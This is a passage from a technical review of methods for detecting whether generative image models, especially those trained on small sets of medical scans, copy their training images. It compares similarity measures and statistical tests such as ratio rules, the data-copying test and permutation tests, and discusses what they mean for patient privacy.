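where f(a) is the embedding of image a. It equals 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) defines the nearest neighbour as the training image for which 1 minus this similarity is smallest. Everything then depends on whether the network f gives copies similar lists.

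Scardace and colleagues built such a network, DeepSSIM, for medical scans. To get many outputs that copied training images, they trained a latent diffusion model under conditions that encourage memorisation. They put between 1 and 15 copies of each of 2,195 brain slices in the training set and gave each slice its own text description, including the patient's age, sex and ID. They then generated 30 images for each slice, which gave 65,850 outputs and about 145 million pairs of a real and a generated slice.

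DeepSSIM learned from a sample of these pairs as follows:

1. Shift and rotate the generated slice until it lines up with the real one, then compute their SSIM with differences in brightness evened out.
2. Randomly flip, rotate and change the contrast of each slice separately.
3. Have the network turn each altered slice into 256 numbers.
4. Adjust the network so that the cosine similarity of the two lists gets closer to the SSIM from the first step.

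The network receives the misaligned slices and learns to predict the SSIM computed from the aligned ones. On pairs held back from training, its predictions differed from the true SSIM by 0.04 on average.

### How well did DeepSSIM recognise copies?

For the test, Scardace and colleagues paired each real slice with six outputs, giving 13,170 pairs. Three of the six were the most similar to the slice according to another index, FSIM, and three were random. Three experts labelled the pairs as duplicate, similar or different. Each measure then sorted the pairs into the same classes using two cut-offs (0.6 and 0.85 for DeepSSIM).

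The main result is the macro F1 score. For each class, precision is the share of pairs assigned to the class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's pairs that the measure finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the plain average over the classes. Calling every pair "different" would score about 25% on this test.

| Measure | Brain, aligned | Brain, misaligned | Chest X-ray, aligned | Chest X-ray, misaligned |
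|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 99.98% | 30.32% | 99.92% | 31.39% |
| DeepSSIM | 81.55% | 81.00% | 77.34% | 76.43% |

SSIM was almost perfect on aligned brain slices, but on misaligned ones it was barely better than calling every pair different, and it found only 1.5% of the duplicates. DeepSSIM found about 91% of the duplicates whether or not the slices were aligned. The X-ray columns come from repeating the experiment with 2,639 chest X-rays, a new diffusion model, a retrained DeepSSIM and 8,000 labelled pairs.

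The misaligned test favoured DeepSSIM, which had been trained on the same kinds of alterations that the researchers used to misalign the pairs: random flips, rotations and changes of contrast. The test was also difficult for SSIM, because mirroring a brain is a much bigger change than the slight displacement one would expect in a generated scan. The drop to 30% is good evidence that SSIM fails on flipped and rotated copies, but we can't infer from it how well SSIM would handle a shift of one or two pixels.

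DeepSSIM was also far faster. On the same graphics processor, SSIM took about 596 minutes to compare all the slices, while DeepSSIM took 65 seconds to compute the embeddings and 2 seconds to search them.

### Were the labels independent of SSIM?

A score of 99.98% is suspiciously high, because it means two cut-offs on the SSIM scale reproduced the experts' labels with at most about five mistakes in 13,170 pairs. The line between "similar" and "different" is a matter of judgement, and people working by eye are unlikely to draw it at the same SSIM value thousands of times. The SSIM scores may have influenced the labels, but the paper doesn't report this or how well the three experts agreed.

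This also matters for DeepSSIM because it was trained to imitate SSIM. If the labels partly follow SSIM, the test favours DeepSSIM over measures trained differently. Choosing the candidates with FSIM doesn't solve this, since it affects which pairs are in the test but not how people label them.

The group revised the test in September 2026. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, introduced an improved network, DeepSSIM++, and new labels for 8,780 pairs of brain slices. They wrote down what each label means in terms of anatomy:

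- **Exact duplicate:** every structure in the real slice has a counterpart in the generated one, with the same position, shape, size and boundary. Only flaws unrelated to anatomy, such as uniform blur, are acceptable.
- **Near-duplicate:** the generated slice is still recognisable as the same brain, but one or more places differ.
- **Unrelated:** the two slices have no meaningful anatomical match.

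Three experts labelled every pair independently. Their agreement was 0.99 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The new standard is much stricter. Going by the published percentages, the experts called nearly a quarter of the pairs duplicates in 2025, but only 385 of the 8,780 pairs (4.4%) were exact duplicates in 2026. The researchers again chose half of the pairs for their high FSIM, so a change in selection probably doesn't explain the drop.

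| Measure | Macro F1, aligned | Macro F1, misaligned | Exact duplicates found, aligned | Exact duplicates found, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 93.91% | 29.54% | 299 of 385 | 0 of 385 |
| Pixel distance | 81.55% | 31.06% | 322 of 385 | 6 of 385 |
| DeepSSIM | 68.33% | 67.16% | 351 of 385 | 321 of 385 |
| DeepSSIM++ | 84.81% | 81.39% | 264 of 385 | 225 of 385 |

SSIM is still the best measure for aligned slices, but it now makes the kind of mistakes expected of a measure independent of the labels. It probably classed most of the exact duplicates it missed as near-duplicates. DeepSSIM's performance fell more, and even pixel distance beat DeepSSIM on aligned pairs. The 2025 results therefore overstated DeepSSIM's performance, although its advantage on misaligned pairs is real.

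Pixel distance found slightly more exact duplicates than SSIM, but with many more false alarms. It labelled about 569 pairs as exact duplicates, of which 322 were correct, while SSIM labelled about 316, of which 299 were correct.

For a search, the order of the scores matters more than the labels, because someone will check the top-scoring pairs anyway. SSIM did even better by this measure when the slices were aligned. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 5% of the other pairs, it caught all 385 exact duplicates, while DeepSSIM++ caught 94%. On misaligned slices, SSIM caught only 12% and DeepSSIM++ caught 91%.

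### What changed in DeepSSIM++

The original DeepSSIM used only the output of its network's deepest layers, which mostly capture large structures. DeepSSIM++ also uses earlier layers, which retain finer detail. This change alone reduced the error in predicting SSIM by about 20%. Its training also covers more kinds of alteration, including shifts, zooming, noise and the uneven brightness that MRI scanners produce. All the changes together reduced the average error from about 0.047 to 0.027.

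DeepSSIM++ found fewer exact duplicates than its predecessor, DeepSSIM, but raised far fewer false alarms. About 75% of the pairs it labelled exact duplicates were correct, compared with 33% for DeepSSIM. Scardace and colleagues consider this a good trade-off for auditing because borderline cases go into the near-duplicate class, where a person can still review them. That is reasonable as long as someone reviews both classes. A researcher who counted only the pairs labelled exact duplicates would miss about a third of the true ones, even on aligned slices.

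DeepSSIM++ compared roughly 200 million image pairs in about 5 seconds. An ordinary SSIM program took nearly 48 hours, and a version for graphics processors took about 90 minutes.

However, speed is a weak reason to use DeepSSIM++ when the training set is very small. The graphics-processor version of structural similarity would compare 10,000 outputs with 300 training images in less than a minute and a half. Comparing each output with every training image in four orientations, and at 11 slight rotations of each, would take 132 million comparisons and about an hour. These estimates assume slices of 112 × 136 pixels, as in the experiment, and larger images would take longer. Trying so many versions also gives unrelated images more chances of a high score, so a comparison with held-out images should use the same versions.

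### General-purpose copy detection: SSCD

Training a network such as DeepSSIM takes effort, so many researchers use one that is already trained. The most common choice is SSCD, the copy-detection embedding that Yu and colleagues used for fine-tuned models. SSCD was trained without labels on a large collection of ordinary photographs. Its training rewards similar embeddings for altered versions of the same photograph and different embeddings for different photographs. This should make it tolerant of cropping, filters and other edits common when people reuse pictures online.

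SSCD's main limitation appears with medical images. It scores two brain slices from different patients as very similar compared with, say, a dog and a car. When Scardace and colleagues applied other researchers' published cut-offs, SSCD labelled practically every pair of aligned brain slices an exact duplicate. With cut-offs tuned to brain slices, its macro F1 was 66.18% on aligned pairs and 41.77% on misaligned ones. It found 191 of the 385 exact duplicates in the aligned test and only 13 in the misaligned test.

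*Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) describes the same problem with microscope images of embryos. The researchers took 50 random outputs for each model and setting and used SSCD to find the training image closest to each output. Earlier studies of varied photographs had treated a similarity above 0.6 as a sign of memorisation. Because embryos look so alike, the researchers raised the threshold to 0.85 after testing how SSCD scored altered copies of real images.

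Embeddings designed to capture meaning can do even worse. Scardace and colleagues tried BiomedCLIP, a network trained on biomedical images and their captions, as part of a method for finding duplicates in large datasets. It found none of the exact duplicates in either test. A caption may identify a picture as a brain, but it rarely describes the exact shape of the folds.

### Embeddings trained on the dataset itself

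Another option is to train the embedding on the same images as the generator. Dar and colleagues proposed this for medical scans in 2023. Their network learns to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of one scan and dissimilar embeddings to different scans. Because it trains only on that kind of scan, it has to learn the differences between patients, which SSCD can miss.

In Scardace and colleagues' test, this method found only 7 of the 385 exact duplicates on aligned pairs and 5 on misaligned ones. Its macro F1 was about 29% in both cases, but this is an unfair measure because the method distinguishes only copies from non-copies and so scores zero on the near-duplicate class. A fairer comparison is at a 5% false-alarm rate, where the method caught 23% of the exact duplicates on aligned pairs, compared with 54% for SSCD.

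This is a poor result, but I would not discard the approach because of it. Scardace and colleagues tested a competitor to their own method on one dataset, and they had to retrain the competitor themselves. They also acknowledge that Dar and colleagues used this approach to find memorised scans even when the outputs were rotated, flipped or different in contrast. One plausible weakness is that a network can learn to tell scans apart by a few conspicuous features, such as the size of the brain's fluid-filled cavities, without using the rest.

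An autoencoder's compressed version of an image can serve as that image's embedding. Comparing these embeddings is fast and can find rotated copies, especially if the autoencoder was trained on rotated images. But each embedding typically has only 100 to 1,000 numbers, and Akbar and colleagues raise the related concern that this may be too few to preserve the fine details that distinguish a copy from a similar scan.

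DeepSSIM++ also belongs to this group, since it was trained on brain slices and on outputs of the generator under test. Scardace and colleagues expect its similarity scores to carry over to other kinds of image, but they expect its cut-offs to need resetting for each dataset.

### Combining measures

A sensible compromise is to find candidates with an embedding and then compare them by SSIM. Fallah and Herzog did this with DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained on photographs. For each of their 880 generated brain slices, they found the nearest training slice by DINOv2 and computed the SSIM of the pair. The average was 0.613, the same as for the nearest held-out slice. Because they computed SSIM only for these pairs, some outputs may have had a higher SSIM with a different training slice. Checking the 20 or 50 nearest candidates instead of one would reduce that risk with little extra computation.

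Another approach is to run separate searches with different measures and inspect the top pairs from each. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) did this for 50,000 CIFAR-10 outputs from a GAN and 50,000 from a diffusion model. One search used SSCD, and the other used the adjusted pixel distance from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which accounts for how close an image's neighbours usually are. The researchers took the 250 closest matches under each measure for the GAN and the 300 closest for the diffusion model. The two measures picked almost entirely different outputs, with combined lists of just under 500 and just under 600 images, so a search with only one measure would have missed nearly half of the candidates.

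## When is the closest match too close to be chance?

A nearest-neighbour search always returns a list of closest pairs, even if the generator has never copied anything, so someone has to decide which pairs are copies. The simplest way is a fixed cut-off, such as counting every pair with an SSCD similarity above 0.6 as a copy. This works fairly well when the training images differ a lot from one another, but badly when they are alike.

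### Why one cut-off doesn't suit every dataset

Majhi and Bagchi generated 2,365 pictures with Stable Diffusion, using the captions of web images that the model had not memorised. Only one had a similarity above 0.5 to the image its caption came from. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore rarely raises a false alarm for varied web pictures.

*Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* raised the usual similarity cut-off from 0.6 to 0.85 because embryos photographed through the same kind of microscope look unusually alike. The researchers chose the new value by scoring altered copies of real images and by visually comparing outputs with their closest training images. They concluded that their four models had not memorised their 85,716 training images.

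This procedure measures how high copies score, but not how often a new picture scores equally high by chance. The researchers could have estimated that from the 1,000 real images they had kept out of training to measure picture quality. If many of those had scored above 0.85 against the training set, the cut-off would have been too low. If none had come near 0.85, a lower cut-off would have caught more of the damaged copies without mistaking new pictures for copies.

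### Baselines from real images

Held-out images are the most direct baseline because no generator produced them, so their similarity to the training set shows how close a match can be by chance. Van den Burg and Williams started from the training images instead. They divided each one's distance to the closest held-out image by its distance to the closest output. Distances of 0.20 and 0.05, for example, give a ratio of 4. Any ratio above 1 means that an output was closer to the training image than any held-out image was.

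The comparison should use equal numbers of generated outputs and held-out images. With 10,000 outputs and 200 held-out images, the closest output will usually be nearer to a training image than any held-out image is, simply because there are 50 times as many outputs. Van den Burg and Williams think such comparisons work better for detecting memorisation across a whole model than for judging a particular image.

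When a dataset has only a few hundred images, holding some out leaves too few for training. The distances between the training images can serve as a baseline without holding any out. If the images are independent examples from one source, the distance from one of 300 training images to the nearest of the other 299 has the same distribution as the distance from a new image from that source to the nearest of 299 training images.

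Tang, Ishii and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in *ScoreDial*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 with LoRA on four small collections so that users could request, for example, a tyre that looks more or less slippery. They checked 50 outputs of each kind with SSCD.

| Pictures | Training images | Training images' average similarity to their nearest neighbour | Outputs' average similarity to the nearest training image | Highest similarity of any output |
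|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre treads | 984 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Room interiors | 100 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food | 479 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Soap | 800 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

A similarity of 0.66 is ordinary for food, where it is the average between a training photograph and its nearest neighbour, but it would be extremely high for room interiors. The usual cut-off of 0.6 would have flagged at least one generated food picture and at least one generated tyre as possible copies, although neither was closer to the training set than training images typically are to their own nearest neighbours.

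Even the closest output of each kind was less similar to its nearest training image than many training images are to their own nearest neighbours in the training set. The highest-ranking output, a room interior, was at the 74th percentile of those training-image similarities. If outputs were as close to the training images as the training images are to one another, the chance that all 50 would rank no higher than that would be 0.74⁵⁰, or less than one in a million.

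The tyre baseline is much weaker. Tang and colleagues started with 534 tread patterns and added three flipped versions of 150 of them, for a total of 984 images. About 600 of these therefore have a flipped twin in the set, and the team acknowledges that this raises the baseline. For those images, the baseline largely measures how similar an image is to its own flipped versions, so a real copy among the outputs might not have stood out. Leaving each image's flipped versions out of the comparison would fix this, and neighbouring slices of one patient's scan should be left out for the same reason.

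### How reliable is the ratio rule?

The ratio rule automatically adjusts for crowding because it compares the distance to the nearest training image with the distance to the second nearest. It also needs no held-out images, which probably explains much of its popularity.

Researchers still disagree about how much closer the closest match must be. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) and *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) keep the original factor of three. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.82, and *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* uses 1.5. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) states the rule for squared distances and leaves the threshold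 open. For squared distances, a threshold of one third requires a factor of only √3, about 1.73, so two papers could both report "one third" but require different factors.

A little geometry shows how much these choices matter. Write the rule as d₁ < c · d₂, where c is 1/3 in the original version. Suppose an output copies a training image with a random error of size e, and the next training image is a distance D from the original. In a picture with many pixels, random error is almost perpendicular to the direction of any other image, so the copy lies about √(D² + e²) from the runner-up. It passes the test if

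e < D · c / √(1 − c²).

The chance of a false match is also easy to estimate. Once we know the distance d₂ to the runner-up, the nearest training image must lie somewhere in a ball of radius d₂ around the output. If the training images are spread evenly there, and pictures vary in k independent ways, the probability that it lies within c · d₂ is

cᵏ.

| How many times closer the nearest image must be | Largest error allowed, as a share of D | Chance matches if k = 5 | Chance matches if k = 10 |
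|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 1.82 | 0.66 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1.73 | 0.71 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 13% | 1.7% |

With a factor of 1.5, a "copy" can be almost as far from its original as the next training image is. A rule this loose is reliable only if the pictures vary in many ways. Complex photographs probably do, but standardised scans may not. Applying the rule to images held out of training would measure its false-match rate for any dataset.

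The looser rule may still miss copies. *Smoothing the Score Function* trained a standard diffusion model on 1,000 pictures of pet cats and 200 of caracals, a wild cat with long ears. The paper describes the result as pure memorisation, and its sample pictures are mostly replicas of training images. Yet the rule with a factor of 1.5 flagged only 128 of 1,000 outputs. The rule may have missed many copies, or the samples may have looked more like copies than they were. False matches seem to be rare in this dataset, because the rule flagged only 4 of 1,000 outputs from each of two models trained to copy less.

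Duplicates in the training set cause a more serious failure, because the rule classes a perfect copy of a repeated picture as original. Falkiewicz and colleagues therefore removed near-identical training images from ImageNet before searching for neighbours. Their rule then flagged fewer than 0.05% of outputs, but they rightly do not treat this as a guarantee that the model had memorised nothing.

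Another remedy is to compare the nearest distance with an average over many neighbours, as *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* did with the 50 nearest. If a copy lies 0.02 from each of two identical training images and 0.20 from 48 others, the ordinary ratio is 1 and the rule misses the copy. The average over all 50 neighbours is 0.193, nearly ten times the nearest distance, which makes the copy easy to detect. With 300 training images, 50 neighbours would be a sixth of the whole set, so a smaller number makes more sense. For scans, one could also require the second-nearest image to come from a different patient.

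*Early Signatures of Memorization* calculates an error range for the share of outputs it flags as copies by repeatedly drawing random samples from the outputs it has already checked. The range shows how much that share might change with another batch of outputs, but not how many of the flagged outputs are false matches.

### The data-copying test

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turned the comparison with held-out images into a formal test for a whole generator. It has three steps:

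1. Find the distance from every output, and from every held-out image, to its nearest training image.
2. Pair every output with every held-out image, and count the pairs in which the output is the farther of the two from the training set. Call this count U.
3. Compare U with half the number of pairs, its expected value if the outputs follow the same distribution as real images.

With m outputs and n held-out images, the score is

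Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

If the outputs follow the distribution of real images, Z approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Strongly negative values mean the outputs are too close to the training set, which Meehan and colleagues interpret as copying. Strongly positive values mean the generator fits the data badly.

Suppose there are 500 outputs and 200 held-out images. They form 100,000 pairs, so U should be about 50,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,417. If the output is farther from the training set than the held-out image in only 40,000 pairs, Z is −4.1. A value that low would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tests.

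A generator can copy in one part of the dataset and produce poor images in another, and the two effects can cancel out in the overall Z. Meehan and colleagues found both in a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, with a Z of −8.54 in one group of digits and +3.30 in another. They therefore also propose dividing the images into clusters, computing Z for each and averaging the results. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that the test can still miss copying in awkwardly shaped regions when clusters are used, and that the original test has a guarantee only for copying that affects the dataset as a whole.

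Rare copies are hard to detect with this test even when there are no poor pictures to offset them. If 2% of the 500 outputs are exact copies and the rest behave like held-out images, U is about 49,000 and Z is −0.4. The copied share has to reach roughly 10% before Z falls to −2.

*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) applies the test to generators of 3D objects and treats any negative Z as evidence of memorisation. The paper also warns that a score of zero or above can come from objects so poor that they resemble no training example.

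### A generator with no access to the training set

Majhi and Bagchi object that a strongly negative Z doesn't show copying. A generator that favours typical examples can produce one without any access to the training set.

The demonstration uses 200 training points and 200 held-out points, each with 10 coordinates, instead of pictures. Each coordinate comes from a bell curve of width 1 centred on zero. The generators drew 500 points from bell curves of different widths. Three of them never used the training points, so they couldn't have copied them. A fourth generator copied 20% of its outputs from the training set, with a little noise.

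| Generator | Average distance from outputs to the training set | Average distance from held-out points | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 0.7, no copying | 1.77 | 2.14 | −9.8 |
| Width 1.0, no copying | 2.18 | 2.14 | +0.7 |
| Width 1.3, no copying | 2.69 | 2.14 | +10.3 |
| Width 1.0, one fifth copied | 1.80 | 2.14 | −3.7 |

The generator of width 0.7 keeps its outputs near the centre, where the real points are densest, so they are close to every real point, including the training points. Judged by Z alone, it appears to copy far more than the generator that actually copied.

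Image generators can concentrate in the same way. Some diffusion models overproduce common faces before they start copying. Blur also matters, because a slightly blurred picture is usually closer in pixel distance to every real photograph than a sharp one is. Majhi and Bagchi found that their small diffusion models' outputs were closer to all real images than real images are to one another, while the outputs of some GANs were farther away. In both cases Z was far from zero for reasons unrelated to particular training images.

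They accept that the test is a valid way to check whether an output is as likely as a held-out image to be the nearer of the two to the training set, but a negative answer doesn't prove copying. That seems right, and it applies to any check that shows only that outputs are closer to the training set than held-out images are.

### Shuffling the labels

Majhi and Bagchi's alternative is a permutation test. If a generator has not learned anything specific to its training images, then the labels "training" and "held-out" are arbitrary as far as its outputs are concerned. Swapping them at random should make no systematic difference. The test works as follows:

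1. Choose a score for how strongly the outputs favour the training images over the held-out ones.
2. Compute it with the true labels.
3. Pool all the real images, randomly relabel them as training or held-out, keep the group sizes the same and compute the score again.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often a random labelling scores at least as high as the true one.

With B random labellings, the p-value is

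p = (1 + number that score at least as high) / (1 + B).

The true labelling accounts for the extra 1 in both places. With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

Suppose a generator is trained on three images (A, B and C), while three others (D, E and F) are held out, and it produces one near-copy each of A, B and C. Let the score be the number of outputs that match a training image minus the number that match a held-out one. With the true labels, the score is 3 − 0 = 3. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six images to call "training".

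| How many of A, B and C have the label "training" | Number of labellings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 |

Only the true labelling gives a score of 3, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. If the generator had copied only A and B, the true score would be 2. Four labellings give that score, because four put both A and B among the training images, one for each possible third image. The p-value would then be 4/20 = 0.2, which is almost no evidence of copying.

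The generator that favours typical points no longer causes a false alarm. Its outputs are about as close to held-out points as to training points, so shuffling the labels hardly changes the score. In the example with 10 coordinates, the test gave p-values of 0.91, 0.74 and 0.79 for the three generators that didn't copy, and 0.0005 for the one that copied a fifth of its outputs from the training set.

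The test's reliability depends on how the researcher chose the held-out images. If the researcher split the images into training and held-out sets at random, a cut-off of p = 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however few images there are. If the held-out scans come from another hospital, the generated images could be closer to the training scans merely because the generator has learned what the first hospital's scanner produces. When there are several scans per patient, the shuffling should keep each patient's scans together, because scans of the same person are not independent.

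### How well does the permutation test work?

Majhi and Bagchi tried several scores on 29 small generators trained on CIFAR-10. Four were diffusion models that copied heavily, with near-copies making up at least a fifth of their outputs. Another 24 copied almost nothing: 11 diffusion models with at most six near-copies in 500 outputs, and 13 GANs and variational autoencoders with none. They set aside one borderline model. Where the training set left some images unused, the results below use held-out images from a random split.

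| Test | Copying generators detected, of 4 | Other generators flagged, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-copying test, read in the usual way | 4 | 10 |
| Share of outputs nearest to a training image, with shuffled labels | 4 | 7 |
| Data-copying score, with shuffled labels | 4 | 5 |
| Count of near-copies, with shuffled labels | 4 | 0 |

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should flag about one of 24 generators that don't copy. The usual data-copying test flagged 10. Shuffling the labels reduced that to five, and the nearest-neighbour share flagged seven. These flags are not really errors, because an overfitted generator's output is biased towards its training images. But none of the 24 was copying to any meaningful extent, so a test for copying has to count only matches close enough to be copies.

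The near-copy count's perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because Majhi and Bagchi defined a copy in much the same way as the count does. Their definition used a distance limit of a quarter of the typical spacing between real images, and the count uses a limit of the same kind. A generator with no copies by their definition was therefore unlikely to have many by the count. This agreement wasn't quite guaranteed, because they defined copies using all the pixels but ran the tests on images reduced to five numbers each.

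The choice of limit still matters. When Majhi and Bagchi tightened it to 0.15 of the spacing, the count missed the model trained on 500 images, a fifth of whose outputs were copies. At 0.5, it flagged models trained on 1,000 and 5,000 images that copied almost nothing. They recommend a related score, which is roughly the sum of the numbers of training images copied at every limit up to the chosen one. That score detected the 500-image model at every limit they tried, but in the main comparison it flagged only one of the 24 other generators, about as many as expected by chance.

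One experiment measured how many copies the test needs to detect copying. It started with 500 outputs from a model that copied nothing, some of which were replaced with slightly noisy copies of different training images. The test then compared the outputs with 1,000 training images and 1,000 held-out ones, five times for each setting. With 10 copies, or 2% of the outputs, the near-copy count detected the copying every time. With five copies, it succeeded in three or four of the five runs, depending on the noise. The data-copying score and the nearest-neighbour share needed 50 copies to be similarly reliable.

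The test needs at least five copied images to reach the usual 5% significance level. Each copied image has about an even chance of keeping the label "training" in a shuffle, so if no held-out image has a match, the probability that all five keep it is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. With four copied images, the probability is about 6%, which is above the limit.

Repeated copies of one image don't lower the p-value. If 400 of 500 outputs copy the same scan, half of all shuffles give that scan the label "training" and score as high as the true labelling, so p is about 0.5. The test can therefore miss an extreme case that anybody would notice by looking at the top pairs, so it should accompany that inspection.

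Real copies may also be harder to detect than the artificial ones. The borderline model, trained on 1,000 images for three times as long as the others, made 24 near-copies of 21 images. Even so, the recommended score gave p = 0.02 with a random split and 0.055 with held-out images from CIFAR-10's standard test set. The model's copies may have been rougher than the artificial ones, which had an error of at most a fifth of the typical spacing.

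### Has the model copied this particular image?

The permutation test evaluates a generator as a whole. Testing a single picture requires a different comparison, and it is easy to choose the wrong one for models that take text prompts.

A picture generated from an image's caption will usually resemble that image more than it resembles random images, because the caption describes the image. Given the words "red car on a beach", a model will produce a picture closer to the original red car on a beach than to a random photograph, even if it has never copied anything. When Majhi and Bagchi used this comparison to look for copies among the 2,365 pictures from ordinary captions, they got 596 apparent copies, nearly all of them presumably false.

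The fair comparison is with other captions and their own images. Majhi and Bagchi took 300 captions of images that the model had not memorised, generated 12 pictures from each and recorded the median similarity to the image the caption came from. An image under suspicion then gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of comparison images that score at least as high) / (1 + number of comparison images).

They applied this test to 61 images that other researchers had found Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced. The test confirmed 36 when set to allow an average of 5% false alarms among the images it flagged. The fixed cut-off of 0.5 flagged 39, including 30 of those 36.

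Much of the disagreement arises because the two methods measure different things. The fixed rule flags an image if a single output is similar enough, whereas a median is high only if the model copies the image most of the time. When Majhi and Bagchi used the highest similarity instead of the median, for both the suspected and the comparison images, they confirmed about 46 of the 61. The fixed cut-off was therefore a reasonable guide for varied web pictures, though it comes with no error rate. Comparison images matter much more when the dataset is small and its images are similar.

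### What finding no copies proves

Suppose a researcher checks n outputs and finds no copies. If a fraction q of the generator's outputs are copies, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on q is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n.

| Outputs checked, with no copies found | Copied share of outputs could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
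| 200 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The checks of the embryo models and in *ScoreDial* covered 50 outputs per model and setting or per kind of picture. Even if every judgement was correct, about one output in 17 could have been a copy. Even a limit of 0.6% allows for 60 copies if somebody shares 10,000 generated pictures.

The limit is for the copied share of outputs, and says little about whether the model can reproduce a particular training image. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* spells out the reason. If each output has a probability p of being a near-copy of that image, the chance of getting at least one in m outputs is

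1 − (1 − p)ᵐ,

which approaches certainty as m grows, however small p is. An image that comes up once in 10,000 outputs on average has a 5% chance of appearing among 500, a 63% chance among 10,000 and a 99% chance among 50,000.

These calculations assume that the search recognises every copy. If it recognises only a fraction s of them, the upper limit rises to about 3/(n · s). For example, SSIM detected only 12% of exact duplicates among flipped and rotated brain slices at a 5% false-alarm rate. If a generator's copies were all similarly misaligned, finding none in 500 outputs would still be compatible with up to 5% of its outputs being copies. *A Geometric Framework* labelled the top pairs by eye because it found that SSCD and adjusted pixel distance both missed many copies in CIFAR-10.

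A search can also fail because it compares outputs with the wrong images. Majhi and Bagchi generated 1,576 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2 from prompts known to trigger copying, and matched each prompt to a training image by its caption. When they compared each output only with the image matched to its prompt, their test confirmed no copies. But 1,184 outputs, or 75%, had a similarity above 0.5 to at least one training image. Many training images were product photographs showing the same room with different floors, and the model reproduced the room without matching the floor to the caption. Comparing every output with every training image avoids this mistake, and takes little computation when there are only a few hundred images.

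Generating more outputs narrows the limit and reveals rarer copies, but it also produces more chance matches. If one new picture in 2,000 falls within the cut-off by chance, 500 outputs will contain 0.25 such matches on average and 50,000 will contain 25. The same applies when the cut-off is the closest held-out image's distance to the training set. With 200 held-out images and a generator that copies nothing, about 2.5 of 500 outputs should come closer to the training set than any held-out image does.

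A held-out set of 200 images is too small to distinguish a false-match rate of one in 2,000 from one in 20,000, so someone has to look at the flagged pairs. A stricter cut-off flags fewer pairs but misses more of the blurred and shifted copies.

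## What have these checks found in medical imaging, and what follows for privacy?

Hospitals often have only a few hundred scans of a particular condition, and privacy rules make it hard to combine them with other hospitals' scans. To get more scans that it can share without exposing patients, a hospital can train a generator on its own scans and release the outputs. But generators tend to copy their training scans when the dataset is this small.

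The benefits can be large. Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, trained StyleGAN2 on bone scans from 9,170 patients in Vienna. They then trained a second network to recognise signs of bone metastases, using 181 real scans from an Italian hospital, and it did little better than guessing. Adding about 9,000 synthetic scans raised its AUC by 33 percentage points on average. (The AUC is the chance that the network gives a random scan with the signs a higher score than a random scan without them.)

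Researchers have often skipped the check for copying. Khader, Müller-Franzes and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models for 3D medical image generation*, suggested that their diffusion model could be used to anonymise data and reported that it trained well on only about 1,000 scans. Akbar and colleagues list nine papers, including that one, that used diffusion models to generate medical images, and seven of them don't mention memorisation. Three of those seven used SSIM to measure variety among their outputs, but not to compare the outputs with the training images.

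### A diffusion model and a GAN trained on the same scans

Akbar and colleagues trained a diffusion model and StyleGAN on the same four datasets. Two contained brain MRI slices from 313 and 1,195 patients with tumours. The other two contained 1,300 and 5,216 chest X-rays of young children. For each of 1,000 outputs per model, they recorded the highest correlation with any training image.

| Training images | Generator | Average highest correlation | FID (lower is better) |
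|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 313 patients | Diffusion | 0.985 | 15.9 |
| Brain, 313 patients | StyleGAN | 0.930 | 44.9 |
| Brain, 1,195 patients | Diffusion | 0.957 | 27.5 |
| Brain, 1,195 patients | StyleGAN | 0.919 | 25.3 |
| Chest, 1,300 X-rays | Diffusion | 0.879 | 57.5 |
| Chest, 1,300 X-rays | StyleGAN | 0.838 | 54.7 |
| Chest, 5,216 X-rays | Diffusion | 0.853 | 53.8 |
| Chest, 5,216 X-rays | StyleGAN | 0.844 | 33.1 |

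The diffusion model's outputs were closer to the training images on all four datasets. The difference between correlations of 0.985 and 0.930 is larger than it looks. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one image that the other accounts for, so 0.985 leaves about 3% unexplained and 0.930 leaves about 13%.

On the smaller brain set, the diffusion model also had a much better FID than StyleGAN, so anyone choosing between the two generators by that score would have picked the one that copied more. StyleGAN had the better FID on the other three datasets. The diffusion model's FID was better with 313 patients than with 1,195. Scores from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect this result if copying improved the score.

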